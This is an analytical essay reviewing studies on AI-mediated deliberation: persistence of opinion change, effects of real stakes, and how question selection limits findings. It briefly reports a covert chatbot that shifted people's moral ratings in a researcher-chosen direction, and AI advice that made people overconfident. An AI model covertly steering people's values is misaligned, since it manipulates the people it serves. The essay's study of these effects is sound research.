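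A lasting improvement in how people judge evidence would be closer to what a reflection procedure needs than a lasting answer to one question. In newer experiments, the same chatbot approach also reduced belief in conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that a single conversation might also make people less susceptible to theories about later events. If that holds up, the conversation taught people something they could apply to questions it hadn't covered.

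### Deliberative weekends after three months to a year

The longest follow-ups come from Deliberative Polls, which involve far more discussion than the AI experiments. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up to one such poll, America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend at a hotel in Dallas discussing immigration, the environment, the economy, health care and foreign policy. A control group of 844 only answered the surveys.

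The researchers combined answers on the 26 proposals that most sharply divided Democrats and Republicans into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The table shows the average change in this score since the first survey, for participants only. A minus sign means a move to the left.

| Issue area | Change right after the weekend | Change about ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | −1.17 | −0.34 |
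| Environment | −0.13 | +0.07 |
| Economy | +0.53 | +0.07 |
| Health care | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| Foreign policy | −1.00 | −0.16 |
| All 26 proposals | −0.27 | −0.09 |

About a third of the overall movement in views remained in July 2020, but the lasting effect seemed to disappear when the researchers compared it with the control group's movement. Drop-out is unlikely to explain this, since 491 of the 523 participants (94%) answered the later survey.

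The overall average combines very different results for different topics. Almost none of the shift to the right on the economy lasted, while nearly all of the small shift on health care did. But a pandemic had begun in the meantime, so the health care result may have little to do with the weekend of deliberation.

Participants' voting intentions nevertheless differed greatly from the control group's a year after the event. Just before the 2020 election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among the 463 participants still responding, and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to what they call a civic awakening. Ten months after the weekend, participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing. They also knew more about general politics, such as which party controlled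 the Senate, although this knowledge had not increased right after the weekend. If the explanation is right, an immediate survey would have overstated the lasting effect on policy views and missed the effect on political engagement.

I doubt that the weekend caused a gap close to 24 points. The participants started about a third of a point to the left of the control group on the policy score, which is more than the overall movement during the weekend. The researchers show that the differences between the two groups stayed stable from survey to survey, so drop-out is unlikely to have caused the voting gap, but the groups still differed at the start. They also built a model of voting intentions from the control group's initial traits and opinions. It predicted most participants' intentions well, but underestimated support for Biden among those with middling policy scores. That underestimate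 is better evidence of a real effect than the raw gap is, and it suggests that the effect was smaller.

Changed views seem to have lasted better in an online version, where the follow-up came sooner. Helena's *America in One Room: Democratic Reform*, an undated summary by the organisation behind the project, reports on more than 500 people who discussed election rules by video for the equivalent of a weekend. Support for restoring voting rights to people with felony convictions on release rose from 50% to 65%, and was 58% three months later. About half of the gain remained, before adjustment for the control group. Opposition to letting political parties challenge voters' eligibility at polling places rose from 49% to 72%, then fell to 59%. Support for random audits of ballots rose from 57% to 64%, and the full gain lasted.

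The changes Helena lists all differed significantly from those in the control group. But the summary presents them as highlights, which are probably more durable than the average item. The summary also doesn't give a drop-out rate.

*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, is the study closest to AI-assisted deliberation at scale. In September 2021, 962 Americans discussed climate policy in 104 online groups moderated by software instead of a person. The platform limited each turn to 45 seconds, prompted quiet members to speak, and let each group vote on whether it had covered a proposal well enough to move on. Participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, mostly toward doing more about climate change. A control group of 661 people answered the same surveys.

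The researchers followed up about a year later, before the 2022 midterm elections. They used the follow-up to study voting and do not report how much of the change in policy views remained. Among people who called climate important to their vote, those who had deliberated were more likely than the control group to want Democrats to control Congress. The researchers found no such pattern for crime or threats to democracy, which the groups hadn't discussed.

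This suggests that the event had some lasting effect, but deliberating may have changed how important people consider climate, so those who call it important in the two groups are not strictly comparable. The researchers also estimated how much deliberation raised climate's importance indirectly, through changes in worry, belief and knowledge. The estimates were at most about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The voting analysis includes 1,213 of the original 1,623 people, so up to a quarter may be missing.

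| Study | Length of exercise | Delay | How much remained | Drop-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deflecting the Value Compass* | Up to 10 minutes of chat | One task, about 6 minutes | No detectable difference from the control group | None |
| Costello and colleagues | About 8 minutes | 10 days and 2 months | Nearly all | 14% |
| Helena | A weekend's worth, online | 3 months | From under half to all, on selected items | Not given |
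| Fishkin and colleagues, Dallas | A long weekend | 10 months | A third of the overall policy shift; none clearly beyond the control group's | 6% |
| Fishkin and colleagues, climate | A weekend, online | 1 year | Not reported for policy views | Not given; up to 25% missing from the voting analysis |

Longer exercises did not have more durable effects in these studies. This doesn't show that the effects of eight minutes last longer than those of a weekend, because the subjects, measures and delays all differ. To test the effect of length, researchers would have to randomly assign people to spend an hour or a weekend on the same question, then survey both groups on the same later dates.

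### Information, private thought and practice

More time might also matter because it lets people gather information and reflect as well as talk. The best-known evidence is Goodin and Niemeyer's 2003 research on citizens' juries, in which small groups of citizens study a question before they discuss it. According to Li and colleagues' summary, jurors' attitudes shifted more while they gathered information and reflected individually than during the formal discussions. In Li and colleagues' own experiment, the chatbot likewise caused more of the opinion change to happen in the private stage.

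The order of events could explain part of the jury result. If jurors learn first and discuss afterwards, all the easy changes of mind will happen in the first phase, whatever it consists of. A fair test would have some juries discuss before learning. If the result is right, though, the AI experiments leave out the learning phase, which may be the most productive stage of deliberation, since they give participants a short factual introduction at best.

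In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) followed university students into their daily lives after an ethics class. They assigned 1,332 students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity, with a reading, an optional video and a 50-minute discussion for each group. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

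The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that included meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the other group. In a second study, they again found that students bought less meat after the class.

Students buying lunch had little reason to please a researcher, so their receipts are better evidence of a changed value than a questionnaire would be. The class was no longer than a typical online session, which is encouraging for short exercises. But the seven-point fall in meat purchases was half the size of the difference in opinion, and many students who came to think that eating factory-farmed meat was wrong probably kept buying it.

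### Persistence as a criterion

Checking whether a change lasts is a reasonable first filter, since a shift that vanishes within minutes is a poor basis for any decision. But a lasting change can still be a mistake. The covert chatbot shifted moral ratings in a direction the researchers had chosen, and the effect lasted two weeks. People who learn a false claim from an AI persuader and never find out it was false may hold the resulting view for life.

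A changed view can also fade or reverse because of further thought. Suppose a woman leaves the Dallas weekend supporting a new immigration policy. Over the winter she reads that a similar policy failed elsewhere, talks to a neighbour who works at the border, and changes her mind back. In the follow-up survey, she counts as a participant on whom deliberation had no lasting effect, even though she has deliberated more than participants who never revisited the question. Another participant who returned to his old view because everyone he knows holds it would give the same survey answers.

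Fishkin and colleagues argue that the purpose of public consultation is to find out what people think when they have just heard the competing arguments. The researchers expect memories to fade and one-sided news to influence people again. They still think policymakers should use the judgments people make right after deliberating, and that later reversion doesn't undermine those judgments.

I think this is right for advice on a policy that the next government can repeal, but it is less convincing for values that a powerful AI would act on indefinitely. If people usually abandon a conclusion within ten months, we need to explain why the AI should follow the views they held at the end of the weekend rather than those they held the following summer. One good reason may be that they were better informed at the end of the weekend, but that would need evidence.

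Researchers could learn more by asking for reasons as well as ratings. At the follow-up, they could show participants what they wrote before the session and right after it, and ask which they now endorse and why. Participants who can still give the argument that moved them and explain what is wrong with it have probably reflected further. If they are surprised by their own earlier answer, they have probably just forgotten. Participants may invent reasons after the fact, but a new rating alone can't distinguish further reflection from forgetting.

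### What a procedure lasting years could add

Some kinds of reflection, such as gathering evidence that doesn't exist yet, don't fit into an hour, however good the mediator is. The members of the virtual assembly discussed prisons using only their own knowledge. Over several years, a region could reduce its prison population, measure what happened to crime and to the people released, and report back to the same assembly. Its members might still disagree about punishment, but fewer would be guessing about the consequences.

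People can also live by a revised value and see whether they still accept it. A student who decides in class that eating meat is wrong doesn't yet know what this will mean at family dinners, or whether her conviction will grow or come to seem naive. Many values concern parts of life that people understand mainly from experience, such as caring for a dying parent. An AI can describe such experiences, and a good description may help a lot, but how far a description can replace the experience is an open question that short experiments don't address.

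Finally, people can return to a question. If somebody reaches the same conclusion when she is angry and when she is calm, and before and after she has children, it probably doesn't depend on a single mood or stage of life. A procedure could schedule such returns and bring in new arguments and opponents each time. It could also keep a record of reasons, so that people could more easily notice when a group has changed its mind only because everyone forgot an objection.

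Running the assembly for more years would create other problems. Members might become friends and stop disagreeing, or interest groups might learn whom to lobby. Many members would leave. The Dallas project lost 11% of its participants in about a year, even with the help of a professional survey organisation. At that rate, about 30% would remain after ten years, probably those who most enjoy deliberating. New members could replace those who left, but then it would be unclear whether a change in the assembly's conclusion came from people changing their minds or from the change in membership.

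## Tests with real stakes, in the laboratory and in the field

Asking people the same question a year later still gives them no reason to care what their answer leads to. Nearly everyone in the AI experiments could endorse a group statement without losing anything. They might think, argue or answer differently if somebody were going to act on the statement. Researchers have studied this difference in the laboratory, though mostly outside deliberation, and a few organisations have run consultations whose results they meant to use.

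### What participants stood to gain

Li and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour, or about $10 for an average session. They added a $2 bonus for the quarter of participants in each arm who sent the most messages in the group chat, without telling anyone how they measured engagement. The bonus may have led people to send more messages, but it gave them no reason to care which side of the argument was right, and a group's conclusions about Medicaid didn't affect anyone's health insurance. The bonus probably doesn't explain the AI arm's better discussions, because the same rule applied in every arm and the quality score was an average over messages, so sending more of them didn't automatically raise it.

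No decision followed from the Habermas Machine sessions or from Moral Graph Elicitation. Groups in the live-facilitation experiment did influence a real donation to charity, but it was only about $8 per participant, the money went to other people, and the rules rewarded agreement. By contrast, if reflection were going to guide a powerful AI, some participants would expect to lose by agreeing.

### Three things that stakes might change

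A dairy farmer in an online group discussing a tax on meat and milk might skim the group statement and call it reasonable if she were paid a small fee and the result had no consequences. If the government were going to adopt the group's conclusion, her behaviour could change in several ways.

- More effort: she reads the evidence properly and thinks about objections.
- Stronger attachment to her side: arguments against the tax seem more convincing to her, because her income depends on it.
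- Strategic misreporting: she privately thinks a small tax would be fair, but says that any tax is unacceptable, hoping to pull the compromise in her direction.

If the main effect of stakes is more effort, the existing experiments may understate how well people can deliberate. If it is attachment, they probably overstate how easily people converge. Strategic misreporting is a measurement problem, because the farmer's real opinion hasn't changed but the survey no longer records it. All three could happen at once, even in the same person.

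### Large payments and reasoning errors

The best evidence on effort comes from *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether people make fewer mistakes when a lot of money depends on the answer. In the experiment, 1,236 college students in Nairobi first worked on one type of problem for no bonus, then on another type for a bonus of up to either $1.30 or $130, assigned at random. The larger sum was more than a typical participant's monthly income.

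Every problem had a correct answer. In one, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, 80% of those with cancer test positive, and so do 9.6% of those without it. What is the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer? The answer is about 7.8%, because far more women without cancer test positive than women with it. Most people guess much too high.

Students worked about 40% longer when $130, a month's income, was at stake than when $1.30 was. Yet in five of the six tasks their error rates were statistically indistinguishable. The results rule out improvements of more than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task. Even for $130, between 40% and 90% of answers were wrong. The students did improve on a short test of questions with a tempting wrong answer, where slowing down helps. On the other tasks, the researchers suspect that students lacked the right way of looking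 at the problem, which they couldn't find in a few minutes even with that much money at stake.

A sample of 68 researchers (experimental economists and Harvard students with some graduate training in the field) had expected much more improvement. On average, they predicted a 25% improvement from no payment to the standard payment, and another 25% from there to the very large one.

This is fairly good news for low-stakes experiments. If people reason about as well for $1.30 as for $130, paying participants more in deliberation studies probably wouldn't make their thinking much better. The result is less welcome for advocates of reflection, who can't count on the importance of a question to make people wiser. Participants would need better information or methods, or help from an AI, as well as motivation.

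Moral questions mostly lack an agreed answer, so the result doesn't carry over directly. Enke and colleagues also note that higher stakes often do change behaviour in tasks that involve preferences or strategy. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Earlier studies found that when the stakes are high, play moves closer to what a theory of selfish, rational players predicts. Stakes may therefore matter more for attachment and strategy than for the quality of reasoning.

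### AI advice with money at stake

Researchers can test whether an AI's influence persists when mistakes are penalised by varying access to the AI and the stakes independently. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, did this in three of their five experiments. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Some participants could see its answers, and some gained $0.10 for each correct answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one.

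That makes at most $0.60 in either direction, a trivial sum but more than the base payment of £0.30. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without stakes, then with stakes.

| Experiment | AI advice | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 (812 people) | None | 17% → 21% | 28% → 33% |
| | On request | 1% → 2% | 10% → 17% |
| Study 3 (843 people, reminded of the stakes at every question) | None | 32% → 41% | 28% → 27% |
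| | On request | 2% → 8% | 11% → 16% |
| Study 4 (853 people, also reminded) | None | 35% → 39% | 27% → 27% |
| | Shown automatically | 1% → 7% | 7% → 14% |

The AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, with or without money at stake. In Study 2 it also raised people's confidence on a 100-point scale, from 30 to 76 without stakes and from 38 to 74 with them. Stakes made people more careful with the AI. In Study 2 they requested its advice for 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 without stakes, and in Study 3 for 4.5, compared with 5.3. Their accuracy also rose with stakes, but it stayed well below that of people who had no AI.

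Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of stakes on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but they found no such interaction in any of the three experiments. The AI's effect on that willingness was about as large with money at stake as without. This matters for sign-generalization because the AI's effect on human judgement had the same direction with and without stakes in every experiment.

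Participants didn't respond to the money very sensibly. In Study 2, those who had both AI advice and money at stake got 17% of the questions right and 81% wrong. Under the payment rule, they lost an average of about 38 cents over six questions, when they could have declined every question and lost nothing.

These experiments are evidence about effort, particularly whether people bother to doubt a fluent answer. They don't show how often AI systems mislead people in practice, since the researchers picked questions to make the AI fail, and some newer models got most of them right fairly often. Film trivia questions are also very different from ethical questions. Still, a similar effect would matter in deliberation, because if a well-written statement makes people less willing to stay undecided, a mediator could raise group agreement without resolving any disagreement. Researchers could check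 for this by adding a "don't know" option, separate from the neutral point on the scale, and counting how many people choose it with and without the mediator.

### Hypothetical and real moral choices

Two well-known experiments compared what some people said they would do in a moral dilemma with what others did when the dilemma seemed real. In one, self-interest conflicted with morality.

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave each of 20 participants a £20 note. Each participant had met another volunteer, who was now supposedly connected to an electric shock machine in a nearby room. In each of 20 rounds, the participant could spend up to £1 to weaken or cancel the volunteer's next shock. At the end, a random multiplier could turn the remaining money into as much as £200. The volunteer was actually working with the researchers, and the video that participants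 saw of the volunteer's hand reacting to the shocks was prerecorded.

On average, participants kept £12.52 of their £20. A separate group of 26 people, who only read a description of the situation, said they would keep £1.53. Another 88 people predicted how the two versions would compare, and 74% wrongly expected people to do less harm when the choice was real.

The money caused only part of this enormous gap. The hypothetical version was a short text with one question about the whole £20, while the real version involved 20 separate decisions, a person the participant had met, and a sample shock so participants knew what it felt like. In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues gave people increasing amounts of this context while keeping the choice hypothetical, and their answers moved closer to the real behaviour. The two groups were also too small to give a precise estimate.

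The experiment is most relevant to attachment, if that includes attachment to one's own interests as well as to an opinion. It suggests that people who readily approve of a sacrifice in a paid survey may be much less willing to make it. A deliberating group might quickly agree that rich countries should share the gains from AI with poor ones, but take much longer if the money would come out of its members' own pensions.

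In the other experiment, participants had nothing to gain. Bostyn et al. (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, showed students in Ghent two cages wired to a shock machine, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. The students were told that the five mice would get a painful shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. No mouse was shocked, but the students learned this only afterwards. Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did not press the button, while 34% of the 83 who only read about the situation said they wouldn't.

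The 192 students had also rated ten standard hypothetical dilemmas a week or two earlier. Those ratings did not significantly predict who pressed the button, although they predicted how much students doubted their choice and how uncomfortable it made them. Ratings of the same dilemmas did predict the answers of the students who only read about the mice. Bostyn et al. conclude that research on hypothetical dilemmas "has little predictive value for actual behavior".

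That conclusion is too strong for the data. Each extra point of preference for the greater good on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 1.35 in the real dilemma and by 2.14 in the hypothetical one. The 95% interval around 1.35, calculated from the reported test statistics, runs from about 0.7 to 2.7, so 2.14 falls well within it. The ratings may have predicted choices in both versions about equally well. The students were also, on average, 55% sure that no shock would come, so the stakes in the real dilemma were only partly real to them.

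Later work supports the more moderate reading. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 people chose between letting two people receive real electric shocks and shocking a third person instead. The participants had answered hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier, according to *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, an account in Psyche by one of the researchers. This time, their answers moderately predicted what they did. When they faced the choice again, about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. A single hypothetical question about sacrificing one person for two would not have revealed that concern for fairness.

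The direction of the gap isn't stable either. *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* (Colman, Gold and Pulford, 2019), a commentary on the mouse experiment, reports the opposite pattern in studies where the harm was that children would lose meals. Some differences appear even between hypothetical scenarios. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014) reports that moving the structure of a trolley problem to a more familiar setting was enough to reverse one effect on people's judgements.

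So no simple correction turns a low-stakes moral answer into a high-stakes one. But a review of research on hypothetical decisions, *When piloting health services interventions, what predicts real world behaviours?*, lists some features associated with a closer match between hypothetical and real decisions, including real consequences, decisions that involve people one has a lasting relationship with, and scenarios that leave less to the imagination. An AI mediator could help with the last of these by describing in detail what a policy would mean for particular people, provided it doesn't use the detail to steer participants.

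### Which answer expresses a person's values

Trusting real choices over survey answers makes sense for a company that wants to predict what its customers will buy, but it is much less obviously right for a reflection procedure. When a participant says he would protect a stranger from pain and then keeps £12 instead, he may have discovered that he cares about the money more than he thought. Or he may still believe that he should have paid, and feel that he gave in to temptation.

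On the second reading, the hypothetical answer is the better guide to what he values. Coherent extrapolated volition concerns what people would want if they were closer to the people they hope to be, and few people hope to become someone who accepts £12 in return for a stranger's discomfort. Bialek (2019), in another commentary on the mouse experiment, defends the study of moral judgements even where they don't match behaviour. Plunkett (2019) questions the original analysis but agrees that studying hypothetical judgements can't replace studying real decisions.

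Low stakes might even be an advantage, for the same reason that we don't let judges hear cases involving companies they own shares in. Someone with nothing to gain can consider a question on its merits. But she may also approve of principles whose drawbacks she has never had to picture, and withdraw her support once she does. If an AI acted on such principles, people would be living with rules they endorsed only until they experienced the drawbacks.

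Low stakes don't guarantee sincerity either. Bostyn et al. suggest that virtue signalling, or saying what makes one look good, may influence hypothetical answers more than real behaviour. People taking a paid survey have few motives that compete with the desire to look decent. Anonymous sessions reduce this problem. Tessler and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that people may be more willing to share their true feelings with the Habermas Machine because participants never interact directly and needn't attach their names to their views.

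### Strategic misreporting

None of these laboratory studies tests whether people misstate their views to influence a group's decision, because the participants had no group to influence. Such misstatement may be the most serious of the three effects for a procedure that is supposed to guide a powerful AI. The AI experiments can't reveal it either, because their participants had nothing to gain by lying.

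How much a person can gain by misreporting depends on how the procedure combines people's views. Suppose five people rate how strict a rule should be from 1 to 7, and the mediator aims for the average. Four say 3 and the fifth thinks 5, so if she answers honestly the average is 3.4. If she says 7 instead, the average rises to 3.8, which is closer to what she wants. Tessler and colleagues mention that systems that add up how strongly each person likes an option have this weakness, because participants might dramatically overstate their preferences.

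The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead, so exaggerating how strongly one prefers a first choice does not help. But someone can still try to help her favourite by ranking its strongest rival last, even if she quite likes that rival. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, shows that under any voting rule that doesn't use chance and can select any of three or more options, either one person dictates the outcome or somebody will sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

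The machine also revises its statements in response to what people write, and the revisions give minority opinions extra weight. That seems fair when the objections are sincere. But if people learn about the extra weight, anyone who wants more influence has a reason to criticize a draft they could accept.

Misreporting is harder in practice than in theory. A participant can't tell which rival to rank last without a good idea of what the others want, and in the Habermas Machine's sessions nobody sees the other members' paragraphs. Many people also dislike lying or won't make the effort to work out a strategy.

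Researchers could estimate how much people strategically misreport their preferences by randomly assigning them to two kinds of group. In the first, they would tell members that the mediator's statement will decide a real matter, such as how to spend $500. In the second, they would draw one member at random and carry out whatever she had ranked first. Nobody in the second kind of group can gain by lying, because a member's ranking matters only if she is drawn, and then she gets her own first choice. If rankings differed systematically between the two kinds of group, the difference would be an estimate of strategic misreporting.

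### Consultations with real consequences

Outside the laboratory, some organisations have asked for people's views and then acted on them. In four cases, they used AI or software to gather or combine views, or asked the public how AI systems should behave.

Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders had the most personally at stake. *Using collective dialogues and AI to find common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders* (Konya et al., 2025) describes a process that ran from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. More than 100 people took part, including Palestinians from Gaza and the West Bank. Language models helped draft joint statements from what participants wrote, and a ranking method favoured statements that both sides liked. The final set included demands to world leaders, and each statement had the support of at least 84% of participants on each side.

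This shows that an AI-assisted process can produce joint demands among people whose families are in danger, which no study with a $2 bonus could show. But the participants were peacebuilders, who had already chosen to work toward an understanding with the other side. And because the process selected statements for their broad support, we can't tell from the 84% whether anyone changed their mind.

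In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Pol.is in 2023 to ask about 1,000 Americans to write and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic turned the popular rules into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model, and trained one model on it and another on a list written by its own staff. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report that the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the other and performed about as well in other respects. It was a research model, but Anthropic later added a principle from this exercise, about accessibility for people with disabilities, to the training of its commercial Claude 3 models.

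OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise for its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people from various countries ranked alternative chatbot answers to questions on which people's values differ. OpenAI found that participants' views mostly matched the document. Where they differed, the company made some changes and declined to make others. In both companies' exercises, participants' input affected an AI system, but the company decided what to ask and which answers to use.

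Taiwan's digital ministry held an online assembly on information integrity in March 2024, when fraudulent advertisements with AI-generated celebrities were a growing problem. It sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and selected about 450 of the volunteers to discuss the problem in small video groups moderated by software. That July, Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law that imposed duties on advertising platforms. Audrey Tang, digital minister at the time of the assembly, has credited it with shaping the law. The claim is plausible, but the government already wanted to act against these advertisements, and nobody can observe what it would have done without the assembly.

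For comparison, Tessler and colleagues recall a much older process that had no AI mediator, the 20-year revision of US rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates took part in public consultations, and some of them had their own survival at stake. The final formula weighs ten variables, and medical practitioners and patient groups widely praised it.

| Exercise | Participants | Duration | What depended on the result | What happened to it | What organisers measured |
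|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders | More than 100 | About 3 months | Joint demands to world leaders | Participants adopted a set of shared statements | Agreement on each side |
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 Americans | One round of online voting | A chatbot's training principles | Anthropic trained a research model on them, and used one principle commercially | Votes, then the model's bias and performance |
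| OpenAI's Model Spec | More than 1,000, from various countries | One set of online tasks | Rules for the company's models | OpenAI adopted some changes and declined others | Match between participants' rankings and the document |
| Taiwan's assembly | About 450 | One day | Advice on regulating platforms | Parliament passed a related law | Support for proposals |
| US kidney allocation | Patients, doctors and advocates | 20 years | Who receives a transplant | A new national formula replaced the old one | Reception by doctors and patient groups |

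### An important decision can be a small stake for each person

The results of the two companies' exercises might affect chatbots that millions of people would eventually use. Each participant still had little reason to work hard or to lie, because one person's answers rarely change the outcome when 1,000 people take part. If changing a rule would be worth $10,000 to someone and her answers have a 1-in-1,000 chance of changing it, her expected benefit is $10, about what Li and colleagues paid for half an hour.

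As a deliberation grows, then, the decision can become more important while each person has less incentive to try to sway it. This is mildly reassuring about lone participants but much less so about organised groups, since a company or a church that tells 10,000 supporters what to write has a far better chance of changing the result. Tessler and colleagues note that well-resourced groups already tend to dominate traditional consultations, because they have more time and better coordination. So far, few organisations have had much reason to try to dominate an AI-assisted consultation. A procedure that might settle what a powerful AI values would give every government and large company a reason to try, and today's consultations offer almost no evidence of how well it would hold up.

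### Combining the two kinds of evidence

The laboratory studies have comparison groups, and the best assign people to conditions at random, but nearly all involve individuals who answer alone, with money or shocks as the stakes. The field cases have groups and real consequences, but their participants chose to take part, and none had a control group to show what the process itself changed. Neither kind fully makes up for what the other lacks. We can't tell from 84% agreement among peacebuilders, or from students keeping £12 of £20, whether an AI mediator's eight-point gain in group agreement would hold when the group's decision has real consequences.

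A direct test would randomly vary both the mediator and the stakes, as the film experiments did with AI advice. Let *A* be average group agreement with the mediator and *N* the average without it. The question is then whether the mediator's effect changes when the decision is binding:

`change in effect = (A_binding − N_binding) − (A_survey − N_survey)`

Suppose agreement is 40 points with the mediator and 28 without it in the survey version, and 25 and 20 in the binding version. The mediator's effect falls by 7 points, from 12 to 5, so it is still positive but less than half as large.

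Suitable decisions are fairly easy to find. A university could let randomly chosen halls of residence set their own rules on noise or guests, and a large employer could let teams decide how to divide a bonus. To tell the three effects apart, researchers could record how long people spend reading, and ask for their private opinions again once the decision is final and lying no longer helps. If those opinions are as far apart as they were before the discussion, attachment is the likelier explanation for weak agreement, whereas misreporting is likelier if they have converged but the positions people reported to the group have not.

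Researchers could then raise the stakes in steps, from a few dollars to a month's income, as in Nairobi. If the mediator's effect shrank at every step, that would be a strong reason not to rely on it when the stakes are higher still. A stable effect would be encouraging, but it would have been shown only for sums that participants can afford to lose. No ethics committee would let researchers test agreement by putting people's religion, nationality or entire livelihood at risk.

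## How the choice of questions limits the findings

Researchers also limit their questions to protect participants. A question about race or suicide might distress people or provoke abuse, so experiments tend to leave out the most inflammatory subjects. Groups might respond quite differently to those subjects than to the ones the findings cover.

### Questions as a sample

A study of AI mediation samples both people and questions. If 1,000 people discuss a single question about sugar taxes, the researchers can estimate precisely how mediation affects opinions on sugar taxes, but they learn nothing about how much the effect varies from one question to the next.

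Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1973, when Herbert Clark criticised language researchers for testing people on a small set of words and then drawing conclusions about words in general. Their analyses treated those words as the only ones of interest, but their conclusions required treating them as a random sample from a much larger set. In 2012 Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny showed that social psychologists often make the same mistake with their materials, and that it can raise the rate of false positives far above the usual 5%. Tal Yarkoni later extended the argument to nearly everything an experimenter holds constant. One of his examples is a replication in which many laboratories showed participants the same video of a robbery, so the results were evidence about that one video, however many people took part.

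Suppose researchers pick *Q* questions at random and have *m* groups discuss each one. The uncertainty in the average effect is then roughly:

`standard error = √( τ² / Q + σ² / (Q × m) )`

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effect between questions, and σ is the standard deviation of the change between groups that discuss the same question. Extra groups shrink only the second term. If τ is 10 points and σ is 32, then 40 groups on each of nine questions give a standard error of 3.7 points. With ten times as many groups on the same nine questions, it falls only to 3.4. If the researchers instead spread the original 360 discussions over 90 questions, it falls to 2.0. (The formula treats discussions as independent, which is a simplification, because one group usually discusses several questions.)

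By this standard, the main cohorts in the Habermas Machine study do fairly well. Tessler and colleagues had a large pool of questions and analysed the results with mixed-effects models, which can treat questions as random draws. The average rise of about eight points in group agreement is therefore unlikely to come from a few questions that happened to produce large rises. But this analysis supports conclusions only about the population the questions came from, so it matters how the researchers built the pool.

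### The questions for the Habermas Machine

Tessler and colleagues wrote 175 seed questions and prompted a language model to generate 10,000 questions from those examples. They reviewed the results for safety, ethics, clarity and the potential to stimulate diverse discussion, partly to minimise the risk of offensive commentary. About 5,500 distinct questions remained. Typical ones ask whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service. Many of the roughly 4,500 discarded questions were probably duplicates or badly worded, so the size of the cut doesn't show how much controversy the review removed.

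*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version of the project, in which the researchers generated 3,500 unique questions from 152 seeds. They then removed any that seemed likely to elicit extremist views or discriminatory language, about one in six, which left 2,922.

The pools are also less varied than their size suggests, because each was built from fewer than 200 questions that the researchers wrote. In the 2022 pool, 25 questions were about food taxes, including "Should there be a tax on junk food?" A second question about junk food adds little evidence about how mediation would work on abortion. When judging how well the findings generalize, the number of topics is probably a better measure of sample size than the number of questions. There were about 110 topics in the first study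 and 105 in the second.

Both teams tested their systems on topics that weren't in the models' training data. In the 2022 study, participants preferred the average AI statement to the average opinion by another group member 78% of the time on familiar topics and 76% on new ones. When the researchers compared only each participant's favourite statement and favourite opinion, the AI statement won 65% of the time on familiar topics and about 60% on new ones. This is good evidence that the model hadn't just learned a few stock compromises. But the new topics came from the same seeds and had passed the same review, so they were no more inflammatory than the familiar ones.

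Many of the questions were not very divisive for the people who discussed them. In about half of the rounds in the 2022 study, everybody started on the same side, and Bakker and colleagues suspect that their participants were too alike. Even with vetted questions, when a group in that study started out divided, every member at least somewhat agreed with the main model's statement only 41% of the time. The later study was a harder test, because 77% of rounds in its main cohorts began with some disagreement.

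An invented example shows how much the review of questions could matter. Suppose mediation raises group agreement by 9 points on ordinary policy questions and lowers it by 3 points on inflammatory ones. If 20% of questions are inflammatory, the true average is a rise of 6.6 points. A review that removes four-fifths of the inflammatory questions raises the estimate to 8.4, a modest exaggeration that someone who wanted to use the system for British transport policy could ignore. But if 70% of the questions that a powerful AI would need answered are inflammatory, the average rise on those questions is 0.6 points, and much more of the error comes from the difference between those questions and the original pool than from the review.

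### The virtual assembly, question by question

In the virtual citizens' assembly, every group discussed the same nine questions. Tessler and colleagues chose subjects that earlier participants had rated highly important. They then tested whether opinion across the whole assembly moved in a consistent direction on each question.

| Position | Before | After | Evidence of a shared shift |
|---|---|---|---|
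| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% agree | 75% agree | Strong (P < 0.001) |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% agree | 51% agree | Strong (P < 0.001) |
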